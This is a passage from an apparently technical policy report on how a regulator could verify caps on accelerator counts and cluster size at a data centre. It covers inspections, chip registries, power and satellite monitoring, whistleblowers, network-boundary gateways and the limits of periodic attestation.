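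The operator must also not move anything during the search, because it could wheel servers from an unsearched hall into one that inspectors have already searched. Scher and Thiergart propose jointly monitored gateways through which everything entering or leaving a data centre must pass. A simple version during an inspection would be to post one inspector at the loading bay and another at the door between the halls.

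### Registries of chips

If the regulator knows from a registry how many accelerators an operator has acquired and can account for nearly all of them, the operator could be hiding only a few.

In the registry Shavit describes, an international consortium of governments would monitor the production lines at advanced chip factories, of which there were fewer than two dozen in 2023. Each company that later handled the wafers (the silicon discs from which factories cut chips) or the finished chips would be responsible for them until it passed them on, and would have to answer for any that went missing while it held them. When a chip reached its final owner, the consortium would record its unique identifier under that owner's name, and later owners would report resale or damage.

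Suppose the registry shows that Site A's operator has bought 16,300 accelerators. Inspectors have confirmed 8,000 at Site A and 8,000 at Site B, and the manufacturer's receipts show that 150 went back for repair and never returned. That leaves 150 unaccounted for. Even if all of them were hidden at Site A, the total there would be 8,150, which is below the cap of 8,192. If 300 were unaccounted for, the regulator would have to find at least 108 of them outside Site A before it could rule out a breach there.

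This is strong evidence, but it covers only accelerators registered to that operator, and the cap applies to all accelerators at the site, whoever owns them. A customer could install its own servers there, or the operator could buy accelerators through a shell company, a tactic Wasil and colleagues list for evading financial monitoring. To establish an upper limit on the total at Site A, the registry would need to account for every owner's accelerators.

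Nobody can currently check that no undeclared accelerators are present. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI hardware, which estimates that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could probably trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

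Identifying a chip's owner also does not establish where the chip is. Epoch AI's survey looked only for the largest data centres, and those it identified hold only 15 per cent of the chips. A global registry with gaps of this size could not rule out a breach at Site A, which requires just 193 accelerators, or about one in every 23,000 of the 4.5 million that have no identified owner.

The gaps should matter less over time, because a registry can cover new chips from the day they leave the factory, and old ones eventually wear out or become obsolete. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip is under control, investigators need to search for hidden hardware only once, when an agreement begins. Shavit was already concerned in 2023 about the hundreds of thousands of chips sold before any tracking existed. There are now many more of them, and each year without a registry adds to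 the number that investigators will have to find.

Baker and colleagues propose following random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction instead of tracking every chip. This would be cheaper and should expose large diversions, which is enough for their purpose because they are concerned with the use of thousands of chips over several months. Sampling would not be enough for Site A, because if 200 accelerators in a shipment of 100,000 were diverted, a sample of 500 would include at least one of them only about 63 per cent of the time. The manufacturer already gives each accelerator its own identifier, so a full registry seems worth the extra record-keeping.

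Baker and colleagues also describe a way to make hidden chips useless. The manufacturer could design accelerators to slow down unless they regularly receive a signed licence, and a verifier could monitor which chips obtain one. The verifier would then see any undeclared accelerator that obtained a licence, and any that didn't would slow down. This is the only electronic method that could work on devices missing from the list, but it needs chips that an owner cannot tamper with, and Baker and colleagues doubt that the current or next generation is secure enough. They estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. An accelerator slowed for lack of a licence would also still count towards Site A's cap.

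### Power and cooling

A running accelerator draws power whether or not the operator declares it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a data centre with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 MW, which is 9.6 kW for each server of eight. Koopmanschap and Barten use 10 MW for 10,000, or 8 kW per server. At a round 10 kW per server, Site A's 1,000 declared servers would draw 10 MW, and 25 undeclared servers would add 250 kW, or 2.5 per cent.

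A good electricity meter can register a change of that size, but it is hard to know how much power the declared servers should draw, because accelerators use less when they are waiting for data or for other accelerators. If the regulator's estimate for the declared servers is wrong by 3 per cent, the error is 300 kW, which is enough to hide all 25 undeclared servers. Cooling adds to the uncertainty because it takes more power on hot days.

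Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that such coarse energy monitoring may detect only large violations. They would use it to estimate a facility's total computing from its total energy use, which would show whether a data centre was several times its permitted size. At Site A, it might reveal an undeclared third cluster of 4,000 accelerators, which would add 5 MW.

Measuring each circuit separately would help much more. Suppose the storage, network and office equipment at Site A normally draws 500 kW on its own circuits. If the operator connected 25 undeclared servers to them, the load would rise by half, which an inspector would easily notice. If the operator connected the servers to the same circuits as the declared accelerators, the inspector could ask the operator to idle one circuit at a time and check what was still drawing power. Baker and colleagues propose sensors that compare the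 power draw of AI chips with the work that the operator has declared. The sensors are designed to find undeclared uses of known chips, and Baker and colleagues warn that small deployments could go undetected within the margin of error.

The electrical supply also limits how many accelerators can run at once. If Site A's connection could deliver 12 MW and all of it went to accelerator servers, at most 1,200 servers could run, with 9,600 accelerators. This limit is too loose to demonstrate compliance. It would match the cap only if the connection could deliver no more than 10.24 MW, and even then the operator could run more accelerators by reducing the power to each one. A generator or a second supply line would invalidate the calculation, so inspectors should look for both.

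Measuring heat tells the regulator little more than measuring electricity use. Nearly all the electricity that a server uses turns into heat, so adding 25 servers to a site with 1,000 raises both electricity use and cooling load by 2.5 per cent, and the operator can remove the extra heat with its existing cooling equipment.

Like the electronic checks, power and heat measurements miss accelerators that are switched off. Site A's cap counts those too, so its regulator can use power readings to find a breach but not to rule one out.

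### Satellite images and searches of the grid

Inspectors can use satellite images to look for data centres without anyone's permission. The most useful sign is the cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a facility with the capacity of 10,000 H100s fits in about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers. A row of cooling towers beside a small building is therefore suspicious, since in the United States 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones.

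A facility with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 needs only ordinary air-conditioning units. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a computer program that searches satellite images for data centres. In its test, it found every facility above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. They stress that their figure of 10,000 H100s is based on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

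Site A, at roughly 10 MW, is about the smallest data centre that shows up reliably in satellite images. The 25 servers that would put it over the cap need one-fortieth of that power and could be inside a building already visible in the images. Images can still help inspectors prepare, for instance by showing a building or a row of chillers missing from the operator's plan.

Electricity records do not reveal small sites either. Data centres draw a steady load day and night, as do paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Scher and Thiergart compare the 6 MW that 5,000 H100s need to the consumption of about 5,500 American homes and consider it too small to be a useful sign of a secret data centre.

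These limits explain much of the disagreement among the proposals. Wasil and colleagues are fairly hopeful about infrared images because heat is hard to mask, although they accept that an operator could build underground or pump the heat into a lake. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods. Scher and Thiergart would use them but would not let a verification system depend on them. They argue for tracking chips instead of searching for buildings, because small data centres can work together on one training run, AI chips are easy to hide among other computers, and more than 80 per cent of data-centre power goes to work other than AI.

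Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, similarly find that remote methods let a state acting alone learn only the broad outline of another's activities, such as its investment in computing and power, and that detailed checks need the other side's cooperation. They also make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to split training between distant sites with little loss of efficiency, so verification would have to cover small data centres too. Scher and Thiergart expect the same but suggest that hiding a cluster of 5,000 chips is feasible mainly for a government.

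These works are all mainly about rival states. A national regulator can write a right of entry into the rule, and it already knows where Site A is. Scher and Thiergart say that focusing on data centres may be enough for domestic regulation, where the parties are less hostile. The argument over chips and buildings therefore matters much less for a site cap. Inspectors should search the building, then use the registry to work out how many accelerators might still be missing.

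### Employees and whistleblowers

To bring 25 undeclared servers into Site A, someone has to order and pay for them, someone has to receive them at the loading bay, and technicians have to install and connect them. Any of these people could report the servers to the regulator and say which room to look in.

Wasil and colleagues suggest rewards and legal protection for whistleblowers. They point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. In 2016, three people revealed that the investment bank Merrill Lynch had misused up to $58 billion of customers' money a day. The bank settled for $415 million, and the whistleblowers received $83 million.

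Penalties under a cap would have to be large for such rewards to matter. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, the 200 accelerators in 25 servers are worth about $6.2 million. A $25 million fine, about four times that value, would bring a whistleblower between $2.5 million and $7.5 million.

Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use but are unsure how well they would work, because that depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. A small violation needs fewer accomplices. An operator could also stop employees from contacting the regulator, so Wasil and colleagues recommend regular in-person interviews. At Site A, inspectors could privately interview a few technicians, a purchasing clerk and a guard on each visit. If inspectors interview everyone on the shift, the operator cannot tell who reported something.

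The regulator needs the power to act quickly on a report. Wasil and colleagues describe the challenge inspections of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which can take place at short notice when a violation is suspected. An inspector who knows which room to visit might confirm a breach in an hour.

Reports from employees are especially valuable because the other methods can all fail for the same reason. Suppose the operator bought the 25 servers second-hand through another company and put them in a hidden room with its own generator. The random sample would miss the room, the site's electricity meter would not register the load, and the registry would not list the servers under the operator's name. A regulator who treated these as three independent checks would be far too confident. But the technician who refuels the generator would know about the room, and an inspector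 who asks why the site buys so much diesel might find it too.

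## Checking a limit on how many accelerators are connected

The operator of Site A could exceed the cluster cap even if the count of its accelerators is correct. If the operator joins its two declared clusters of 4,000 accelerators each with fast links, the site has one cluster of 8,000, almost double the limit of 4,096, although no accelerator has arrived or moved. Attesting each accelerator would not reveal the change, because the signed report does not cover the cables connected to it.

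### Where one cluster ends

A rule can define a cluster by the speed of its links. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a threshold of 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) for the computing clusters that companies had to report. In 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed raising the threshold to 300 Gbit/s in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024).

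Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* quotes the proposed definition of a cluster as a set of machines "transitively connected" by networking faster than 300 Gbit/s, with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training. Reaching that threshold would take about 101,000 H100s at 990 trillion operations per second each, so Site A would have been far too small to report. A rule with a cap of 4,096 can still use the bandwidth test to decide which accelerators count as connected.

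"Transitively" means that if machine A has a fast link to B and B has one to C, all three are in the same cluster, even if no cable runs from A to C. To find the clusters, the regulator can draw every accelerator and switch as a point, keep only the links above the threshold, and count the accelerators in each connected group.

The count can change greatly with the threshold. Suppose Site A has two clusters. Each accelerator has a 400 Gbit/s port to its cluster's network, and one 200 Gbit/s link joins the two networks.

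| Threshold | Links that count | Clusters at Site A |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | Inside servers, between servers, between the two networks | One of 8,000 |
| 300 Gbit/s | Inside servers, between servers | Two of 4,000 |
| 500 Gbit/s | Inside servers only | 1,000 of eight |

With the same wiring, Site A breaches its cap if the connection threshold is 100 Gbit/s and complies if it is 300. At 500, the cap is meaningless because 1,000 servers working on one job would count as 1,000 clusters. Networks also get faster, and Steptoe reports that the bureau expected to update its figures over time.

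A threshold for each link has a further weakness. An operator could run 20 links of exactly 100 Gbit/s side by side. None of them exceeds the threshold, but together they carry 2,000 Gbit/s. Site A's rule therefore adds the links up. The operator must be able to divide its accelerators into groups of at most 4,096 so that, for each group,

*b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₘ ≤ 100 Gbit/s,

where *b*₁ to *b*ₘ are the capacities of all the links that leave the group. The sum includes links to storage and the internet, because two clusters could exchange data through a shared storage system. Each link counts at the highest speed its hardware supports, since an operator can change a speed setting in seconds. The only exception is a link that runs through a limiter under the regulator's seal.

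Baker and colleagues treat computing power equal to thousands of high-end chips as one large-scale cluster if a single entity controls it, even when the chips are in many places. They acknowledge that this usage is unconventional. Under their definition, Site A would have one cluster of 8,000 chips however they were wired. This definition is easier to check than one based on links, but a cluster cap would then add nothing to a cap on the operator's total.

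### What a slow link does to joint training

The right limit on outside links depends on how much data two clusters must exchange to train one model. In the simplest method, data parallelism, each cluster holds a full copy of the model and processes half of the training data. After each step, the clusters exchange their gradients, which are lists of proposed changes to the model, and apply the average.

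Suppose Site A's operator trains a model with 100 billion parameters and processes 20 million tokens (pieces of text) in each step. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a step needs 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. At 50 per cent utilisation, a cluster of 4,000 H100s takes about 6 seconds per step, and two such clusters sharing the work take about 3. The two clusters must exchange gradients, which contain one number per parameter. At two bytes per number, that is 200 gigabytes, or 1,600 gigabits, in each direction.

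If *b* is the speed of the link in Gbit/s and the clusters exchange gradients every *k* steps, the average time per step in seconds is

*t* = 3 + 1,600 ÷ (*b* × *k*).

| Link between the clusters | Exchange after every step | Exchange every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 1,603 s | 19 s |
| 10 Gbit/s | 163 s | 4.6 s |
| 100 Gbit/s | 19 s | 3.2 s |
| 300 Gbit/s | 8.3 s | 3.1 s |
| 1,600 Gbit/s | 4 s | 3 s |

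Joint training is worthwhile only if it takes less than the 6 seconds that one cluster needs alone. If the clusters exchange gradients after every step, this requires a link faster than about 530 Gbit/s, or about 270 Gbit/s if the operator can send the gradients while the accelerators are still computing. Site A's limit of 100 Gbit/s would make this kind of training pointless, because the joint run would take three times as long as a run on one cluster.

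With an exchange every 100 steps, the same limit adds only 0.2 seconds to each step, and the break-even speed falls to about 5 Gbit/s. The trained model would probably be somewhat worse, because its two copies drift apart between exchanges. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, by O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, warns that as such decentralised methods improve, large-scale training may become feasible over deliberately slow links. A regulator who bases the limit on today's standard practice may therefore have to lower it a hundredfold.

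### Connections inside servers and racks

Accelerators are connected at four levels. The speeds in this table come from Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*.

| Level | Typical link | Best evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a server | NVLink, 7,200 Gbit/s; PCIe, 1,024 Gbit/s | Opening a sample of servers | Very small, with eight accelerators per server |
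| Within a rack | NVLink through switches | Attestation of the whole rack | Cables that leave the rack |
| Between racks | Network cards, up to 800 Gbit/s | Switch records, port counts, cabling | Spare ports and edited records |
| Between buildings | Optical fibre | Inspection of cable entries, traffic records | Fibres missing from the site plan |

Inspectors have to consider both NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between accelerators, and PCIe, which connects an accelerator to the rest of its server. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an operator barred from connecting accelerators directly could send the data over PCIe to the server's main processor and then on to other accelerators. This would be slower, but averaging gradients across two clusters requires far less speed than NVLink provides.

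A server with eight accelerators cannot by itself breach Site A's cluster cap of 4,096, so the links inside it matter little there. In newer systems, the basic unit is the rack. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, for example, connects 72 GPUs through NVLink switches. An operator could connect 56 of these racks, with 4,032 accelerators, and stay under the cap, but a 57th would bring the total to 4,104.

In a June 2026 talk, Nertney and Gilson presented NVIDIA's work on attesting the GPUs, processors and switches of a Vera Rubin NVL72 as one trusted system. They listed binding separate components together among the problems the industry still has to solve. Without that binding, a rack can pass attestation even if a switch in another rack answers in place of its own (a relay attack) or someone has swapped one genuine part for another (a substitution attack).

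If NVIDIA solves this, a regulator could check 56 rack-level results instead of 4,032 separate ones. Unlike the separate results, the rack-level results would show which accelerators are wired together, but they would still not rule out a cable from a rack to a second cluster.

### Switches, ports and cables

No single device holds information about the whole network between racks. According to O'Gara and colleagues, a server's processor can detect only its own connections, and network cards and switches receive information only about the devices directly attached to them. Operators use management software to map the whole network. O'Gara and colleagues consider this software the easiest source of information when the operator cooperates, but doubt that a regulator could rely on it to resist tampering. Data centres also use different network layouts and equipment from several suppliers, each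 with its own tools.

The regulator can assemble the map itself by collecting each switch's configuration and list of neighbours. A link between two switches should appear in both switches' lists, so an operator who wants to hide the link has to edit both consistently. The lists would be more credible if the switches attested their firmware. Without attestation, the regulator should treat the lists as part of the operator's declaration and compare them with the hardware.

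Counting switch ports is a good way to check how many accelerators are connected. Suppose each cluster at Site A uses switches with 128 ports of 400 Gbit/s. The lower layer has 63 switches, each with 64 ports for accelerators and 64 for links to the upper layer, which has 32 switches. The 95 switches have 12,160 ports in total. The accelerators use 4,000 of them, and the 4,032 links between the layers use one port at each end, or 8,064. That leaves 96 free ports.

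Two of those 96 free ports, cabled to the other cluster, would provide 800 Gbit/s, enough for the clusters to train together and exchange data after every step. The inspector therefore has to account for every free port. Plugging and sealing the ports is better than recording them as empty, because a technician can insert a cable within a minute after the inspector leaves. The operator will need a few ports for repairs and can request a new seal when it uses one of them.

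Each cluster has about 8,000 network cables, too many to trace one by one. If the rule requires each cluster to be in a separate hall or locked cage with only a few openings for cables, inspectors need to trace only the cables that leave it, which would be a few dozen at most in a well-planned hall. The same approach works between buildings. Inspectors compare each duct in the outer wall with the site plan and ask where every fibre goes, including unused ones, since an operator could start using those later without laying new cable.

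A demonstration cannot replace this search. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel et al., 2024) suggests setting a computing puzzle that only a large number of machines in one place could solve in time. Such a test could show that 4,000 accelerators can work together, but not that 8,000 can't, because an operator hiding a link would leave it unused during the test.

### Recording the traffic that crosses the boundary

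If every cable leaving a cluster passes through one point, the regulator can watch that point continuously. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, presents a design for a device that does this, called a Secure Gateway Device. The device is meant to stop an operator from secretly sending out the results of undeclared computing work.

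1. The device overwrites the free fields in each packet's header, where the operator could hide messages. It uses random numbers to which the operator and the verifier have both contributed.
2. It holds the packets for a moment and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries no information.
3. It computes a hash of the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier. A passive optical splitter gives the operator a copy of that signal, so that it can confirm that nothing else is leaking out.
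4. The operator stores the original data. The verifier can later pick any hash and demand that the operator supply the matching data to a secure facility, which reruns the computation and checks the result.

Neither side has to trust a processor that the other controls, because each can observe the signals through splitters.

The paper places the device at the edge of the data centre, where it captures traffic with the outside world. At Site A, traffic between the two clusters would stay on site and not pass through the device. The regulator would need a gateway at the edge of each cluster, which the design seems to allow, since Cankaya and colleagues expect operators to divide the work among many devices at lower levels of the network.

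The paper leaves the links between accelerators to later work, probably because of the volume of data. At full load, the 4,000 ports of one Site A cluster would carry 200 terabytes a second. A complete record of that traffic would reach 1,260 petabytes in under two hours, which is the paper's upper estimate for a year of outside traffic from a data centre with 100,000 GPUs.

Storing that year of outside traffic would take about €22.5 million in hard drives, which Cankaya and colleagues put at less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. Scaled to Site A, the same approach would need about 100 petabytes of storage, costing about €1.8 million. The estimate assumes the operator sends every token in a separate message with 200 bytes of packaging, so the real figure could be several orders of magnitude lower. A demonstration device would cost roughly as much as employing a small team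 of engineers for a few months, and its parts would be fairly cheap.

Under the same assumptions, an honest operator with 4,000 accelerators all serving text to customers at full speed would send about 13 Gbit/s out of the cluster, or under 2 Gbit/s with ten tokens in each message. A limit of 5 Gbit/s, low enough to make even occasional gradient exchanges unattractive, would therefore be tolerable for a text service. An operator that handles video or regularly moves large datasets would find it much harder to accept.

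Cankaya and colleagues have not tested the device in hardware. It works only if it is the only path out of the cluster, which depends on the cabling inspection and continued physical monitoring. It cannot detect accelerators that the operator never declared. The design also does not restrict hidden messages in incoming traffic. This is less serious at Site A than in general because each cluster has its own gateway, so traffic from one to the other has already passed through a gateway on its way out.

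The largest weakness the paper identifies is that an operator can hide information in the model's own answers, at about 0.1 bits per token. For a data centre with 200,000 GPUs, this adds up to 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This weakness hardly matters for a cluster cap, because a cluster of 4,000 GPUs would have only 0.8 megabits per second, and at that rate a single exchange of gradients in the worked example would take 23 days.

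A regulator that enforces only a cluster cap could therefore use something much simpler than the Oxford design. The regulator needs to know how much data crosses the boundary and where that data goes. A sealed device that counts traffic and limits its speed would provide most of this information without requiring the operator to store its customers' data.

### Enforcing the limit in hardware or software

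A rule could require equipment that prevents the operator from joining its clusters, instead of relying on checks of whether it has done so. O'Gara and colleagues describe two versions. In the "fixed set", the accelerators in a group can communicate at high speed only with one another and have severely limited connections to anything outside. In the "adjustable cap", each accelerator checks the cryptographic identity of the others before exchanging data and accepts no more than a set number. Only an authorised body, such as a regulator, can change that number.

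A fixed set suits a cap like Site A's, but it complicates repairs. At the replacement rate of 0.45 per cent a year cited earlier, each cluster would need about 18 new accelerators every year, and someone would have to authorise each one to join. O'Gara and colleagues list how to do this securely as an open question.

Petrie and Aarne describe how encryption could enforce an approved configuration. The operator first declares a map of which devices may send data to which. A secure processor attached to each accelerator reads the map and requests permission from an outside authority, which can attach limits on bandwidth or time. If the authority approves, it returns a certificate and the public keys of the approved recipients. The sending processor then creates a session key, encrypts its outgoing data with it, and gives the key only to those recipients. Any other device that receives the data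 cannot read it. Switches that process data on the way would need their own secure processors.

At Site A, the regulator could approve two maps of 4,000 accelerators each and refuse any map that connected the two groups. It would also receive a record of every configuration before work began, which would be useful even if it never refused a map.

The accelerators at Site A could not do this today. The H100 has dedicated circuits to encrypt its PCIe traffic, but O'Gara and colleagues think NVLink would probably need similar circuits. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all NVLink traffic on an H100 would take about 3 per cent of its computing power. They expect that chips with built-in controls would displace older ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturer starts work. Replacing the network cards in existing servers would be faster, but large cloud companies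 have their own network hardware and would find the change costly.

Even a good mechanism is vulnerable to data parallelism. O'Gara and colleagues note that a small number of compromised devices could bridge two supposedly separate clusters by carrying the averaged gradients between them. In the worked example, two such devices in each cluster would be enough with 400 Gbit/s ports. By comparison, an operator would have to compromise all 8,000 chips to defeat a licence requirement on every chip. Hardware enforcement would therefore reduce the number of cables that inspectors have to worry about, but they would still have to look for a bridge.

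Software controls would be quicker to introduce but easier to remove. One example is the clustering-prevention software in the withdrawn American draft of March 2026. TrendForce does not describe how it would have worked. If it ran on servers the buyer controlled, the buyer could have altered or replaced it. Putting the control in firmware would be more secure, because secure boot would reject an altered version.

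### Sites with mixed hardware

All of this is harder when a cluster contains equipment from several makers. In 2024 Reuel and colleagues listed two relevant problems as open. The first was how remote attestation should work for "disaggregated machines", whose components are in separate boxes joined by a network, or for combinations of different types of device. The second was how to restrict cluster configurations, which might require new protocols and hardware features. At that time, most accelerators could not extend confidential computing across several chips.

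Progress has been greatest on that last point. NVIDIA now has a confidential-computing solution that covers several machines, and its work on the Vera Rubin NVL72 covers a system with several types of component. But NVIDIA designs the GPUs, processors and NVLink switches in that rack, so it can set one format for all of them. Nertney and Gilson report inconsistent implementations across the industry and gaps in the standards for attestation policy. This suggests that a cluster with NVIDIA accelerators and another company's switches is still far from producing a single result.

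Petrie and Aarne have since written a detailed protocol for restricting configurations, though it is still a proposal. They aim for a design that works with different types of accelerator, but O'Gara and colleagues still ask how a regulator could securely identify a mix of devices and combine their separate attestations into one count.

Boundary controls largely avoid the difficulty, because a device can measure traffic on a fibre regardless of which company made the accelerators behind it. If Site A replaced half of one cluster with AMD accelerators, the regulator would have to revise its attestation procedure, but the port count, the sealed openings and the traffic limit would work as before.

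## What dated checks show about a whole period

On 30 September, Site A's operator signs a statement that the site stayed within its cap throughout the third quarter. The regulator's file for those 92 days contains these results:

- On 1 July, all 8,000 declared accelerators answered a challenge.
- On every later day, each of them answered another.
- On 14 August, inspectors searched the site and found no undeclared servers.
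- On 30 September, they searched again, with the same result.

The file is evidence that at least 8,000 accelerators existed and worked at 92 known moments, and that the site was very probably within its cap on two days. But every result in the file would have been the same if the operator had kept 25 extra servers at the site from 3 to 10 September.

### Freshness

An answer is fresh if the device computed it after the verifier asked. To ensure this, the verifier includes a nonce, a random number, in each challenge. *Remote Attestation* (2021), a literature review, describes an attack that is possible without a nonce. The attacker requests a report from a healthy machine, infects the machine, and hands over the saved report when the real verifier asks for one. A nonce prevents this because the saved report would not match the new request.

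A nonce only stops the reuse of old reports. The review is therefore too generous when it calls nonces the usual countermeasure to "time of check to time of use" (TOCTOU) attacks, which exploit the interval between a check and the moment when someone relies on it. De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues (2020), in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, point out that ordinary attestation gives no information about a device before a check or between checks. In their example, electricity sensors attest once a day or once per billing cycle, so an attacker can install software that falsifies the readings and restore the approved software just before each check.

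*Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation* (2018) defines "temporal consistency" as the attested memory not changing while the device computes its answer. The term covers only the measurement itself, not any longer period. Without this property, malware could evade the measurement by moving around in memory while the device computes.

Daily checks, such as those of NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, therefore cover very little time. If each exchange takes four seconds, 92 daily checks cover 368 seconds, or about six minutes of a 2,208-hour quarter. For 8,000 accelerators, the regulator would collect 736,000 passed checks and still have no direct evidence about 99.995 per cent of the quarter.

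Frequent checks give some indirect evidence about where declared accelerators are between checks. To use a declared server in another town between two daily checks, the operator would have to move it there, install it, do the work and bring it back in less than 24 hours. If the operator could not predict the hour of the check, this would rarely be worth trying. Undeclared servers don't have to be back for a check, so the checks give no such evidence about them.

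### What a device can record between challenges

Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik (2017), in *ERASMUS*, proposed that devices measure themselves on a schedule and keep the results for a verifier to collect later. At time *t* the device stores

*M*ₜ = ⟨*t*, H(*mem*ₜ), MAC(*K*; *t*, H(*mem*ₜ))⟩,

where H(*mem*ₜ) is a fingerprint of its memory and the MAC is a code that only a holder of the secret key *K* can compute. Two intervals then matter separately. The shorter the time between measurements, *T*_M, the less chance a change has to come and go unrecorded. The shorter the time between collections, *T*_C, the sooner the verifier learns of it. The device needs room for at least *T*_C ÷ *T*_M records, or it will overwrite some before anyone has read them.

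With hourly measurements and one collection a quarter, each accelerator at Site A would store 2,208 records. At 72 bytes each, the records would take up about 160 kilobytes per accelerator and 1.3 gigabytes for the whole site. Collection is also quick. Carpent and colleagues found that a small 1 GHz board took 0.015 milliseconds to hand over stored records and 285.6 milliseconds to make a new measurement on request. They suggest doing both in the same collection, so that the verifier gets the history and a fresh measurement together.

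The records can be kept in ordinary storage, because malware without the key cannot forge a record and a missing record is itself suspicious. The clock, however, needs protection. Malware able to reset it could delete an incriminating record, turn the clock back, and remove itself. The device would then make a clean measurement for the same hour.

At Site A the operator is the party to guard against, which creates two problems for the design. First, a regulator that shared the key *K* could also forge records, so an operator could dispute them. Public-key signatures, which Carpent and colleagues allow with more overhead, would prevent this dispute. The second problem is harder to solve, because *ERASMUS* protects the clock against software but the operator can open the machine. Shavit accepts that someone with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's attestation, but argues that most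 such attacks damage the chip in ways that a later inspection would find. Even with self-recorded histories, inspectors would therefore still need to examine a sample of the chips.

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues object that malware can still come and go between two self-measurements, and that measuring often enough to prevent this could leave a small device with little time for its main task. Their design, RATA, adds hardware that records the time of the last change to program memory in a protected area, which the attestation also covers. A single attestation therefore shows how long the memory has been unchanged. If an accelerator at Site A reported on 30 September that its firmware last changed on 12 June, the regulator would know that the firmware had not changed all quarter.

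RATA seems the better model for a regulator, but it was designed for microcontrollers with a few kilobytes of memory, and data-centre GPUs are much more complicated. NVIDIA mentions no comparable history of firmware changes in its announcement of Fleet Intelligence. In another variant, which *DB-PAISA* (2024) describes as non-interactive attestation, the device sets the timing of its reports and can compare its own software with the approved version. This saves the verifier work, but a regulator should keep its own reference values and not let the operator's equipment do the comparison.

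Even a perfect history covers only the device that keeps it, so it cannot reveal an undeclared server.

### The chance of catching a temporary excess

Searches of the site can catch undeclared servers, so the regulator needs to know how many searches to make. Let an excess last *d* days in a period of *T* days, and let *q* be the chance that one check would reveal the excess if it took place on one of those days. A check on a random day falls within the excess with probability *d* ÷ *T*, so it reveals the excess with probability *qd* ÷ *T*. The chance that the excess escapes *n* independent checks is

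(1 − *qd* ÷ *T*)ⁿ.

The IAEA calculates detection probability in the same way, multiplying the selection probability (the chance of looking while evidence exists) by the identification probability (the chance of recognising the evidence).

For an excess of seven days in a 92-day quarter and a search that never fails (*q* = 1), 12 checks leave a chance of (85 ÷ 92)¹², or 39 per cent, that the operator escapes. They catch the excess 61 per cent of the time. The result depends heavily on how long the excess lasts:

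| Length of the excess | Chance that 12 checks catch it | Checks needed for 95 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12% | 275 |
| 7 days | 61% | 38 |
| 14 days | 86% | 19 |
| 30 days | 99% | 8 |

A real search has a *q* below 1. For the search of 115 server positions described earlier, *q* is about 95 per cent if there are 25 undeclared servers and inspectors can reach every position. Twelve such searches a quarter have a 59 per cent chance of detecting a seven-day excess, and the regulator needs 40 to raise that chance to 95 per cent. At 19 hours each, the 40 searches would take about 770 hours a quarter, the full working time of one and a half inspectors. If the operator hid 13 of the 25 servers in a room that inspectors did not know about, *q* would fall to 77 per cent and the regulator would need 50 searches for the same 95 per cent chance.

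If the excess consists of undeclared servers and the check is attestation alone, *q* is zero, and no number of rounds will detect the excess. A regulator that has made 92 daily challenges and 12 searches should therefore use *n* = 12 in the formula, not 104.

Whether a regulator needs the 38 searches a quarter shown in the table depends on how much harm a short excess does. Running 25 extra servers for a week would add about 0.2 per cent to the computing that Site A can do in a quarter, which hardly seems worth the risk of a fine. An operator with a serious reason to cheat would want more servers or more time. If it ran extra servers for a month, eight searches would be enough. Repeated short excesses are also easier to catch. With 12 searches a quarter, an operator that exceeded the cap for a week in every quarter would have about a 98 per cent chance of being caught at least once in a year.

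The IAEA makes a similar judgement when it decides how often to check nuclear material. It estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb. The estimate is 7 to 10 days for highly enriched uranium already in metal form, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors should normally verify a stockpile of highly enriched uranium like Iran's every month, according to the Associated Press article *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). The regulator of a cap could likewise estimate how long an operator would need to finish a training run that mattered, and set the number of searches accordingly.

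### Fixed and unpredictable dates

The formula assumes that the operator cannot predict the checks. If inspectors came every Monday, the operator could bring in extra servers every Monday evening, remove them every Sunday, and pass all 14 inspections while being over the cap for most of the quarter. The 14 visits would still be certain to catch any excess that lasted a full seven days, whereas random visits need 38 for a 95 per cent chance.

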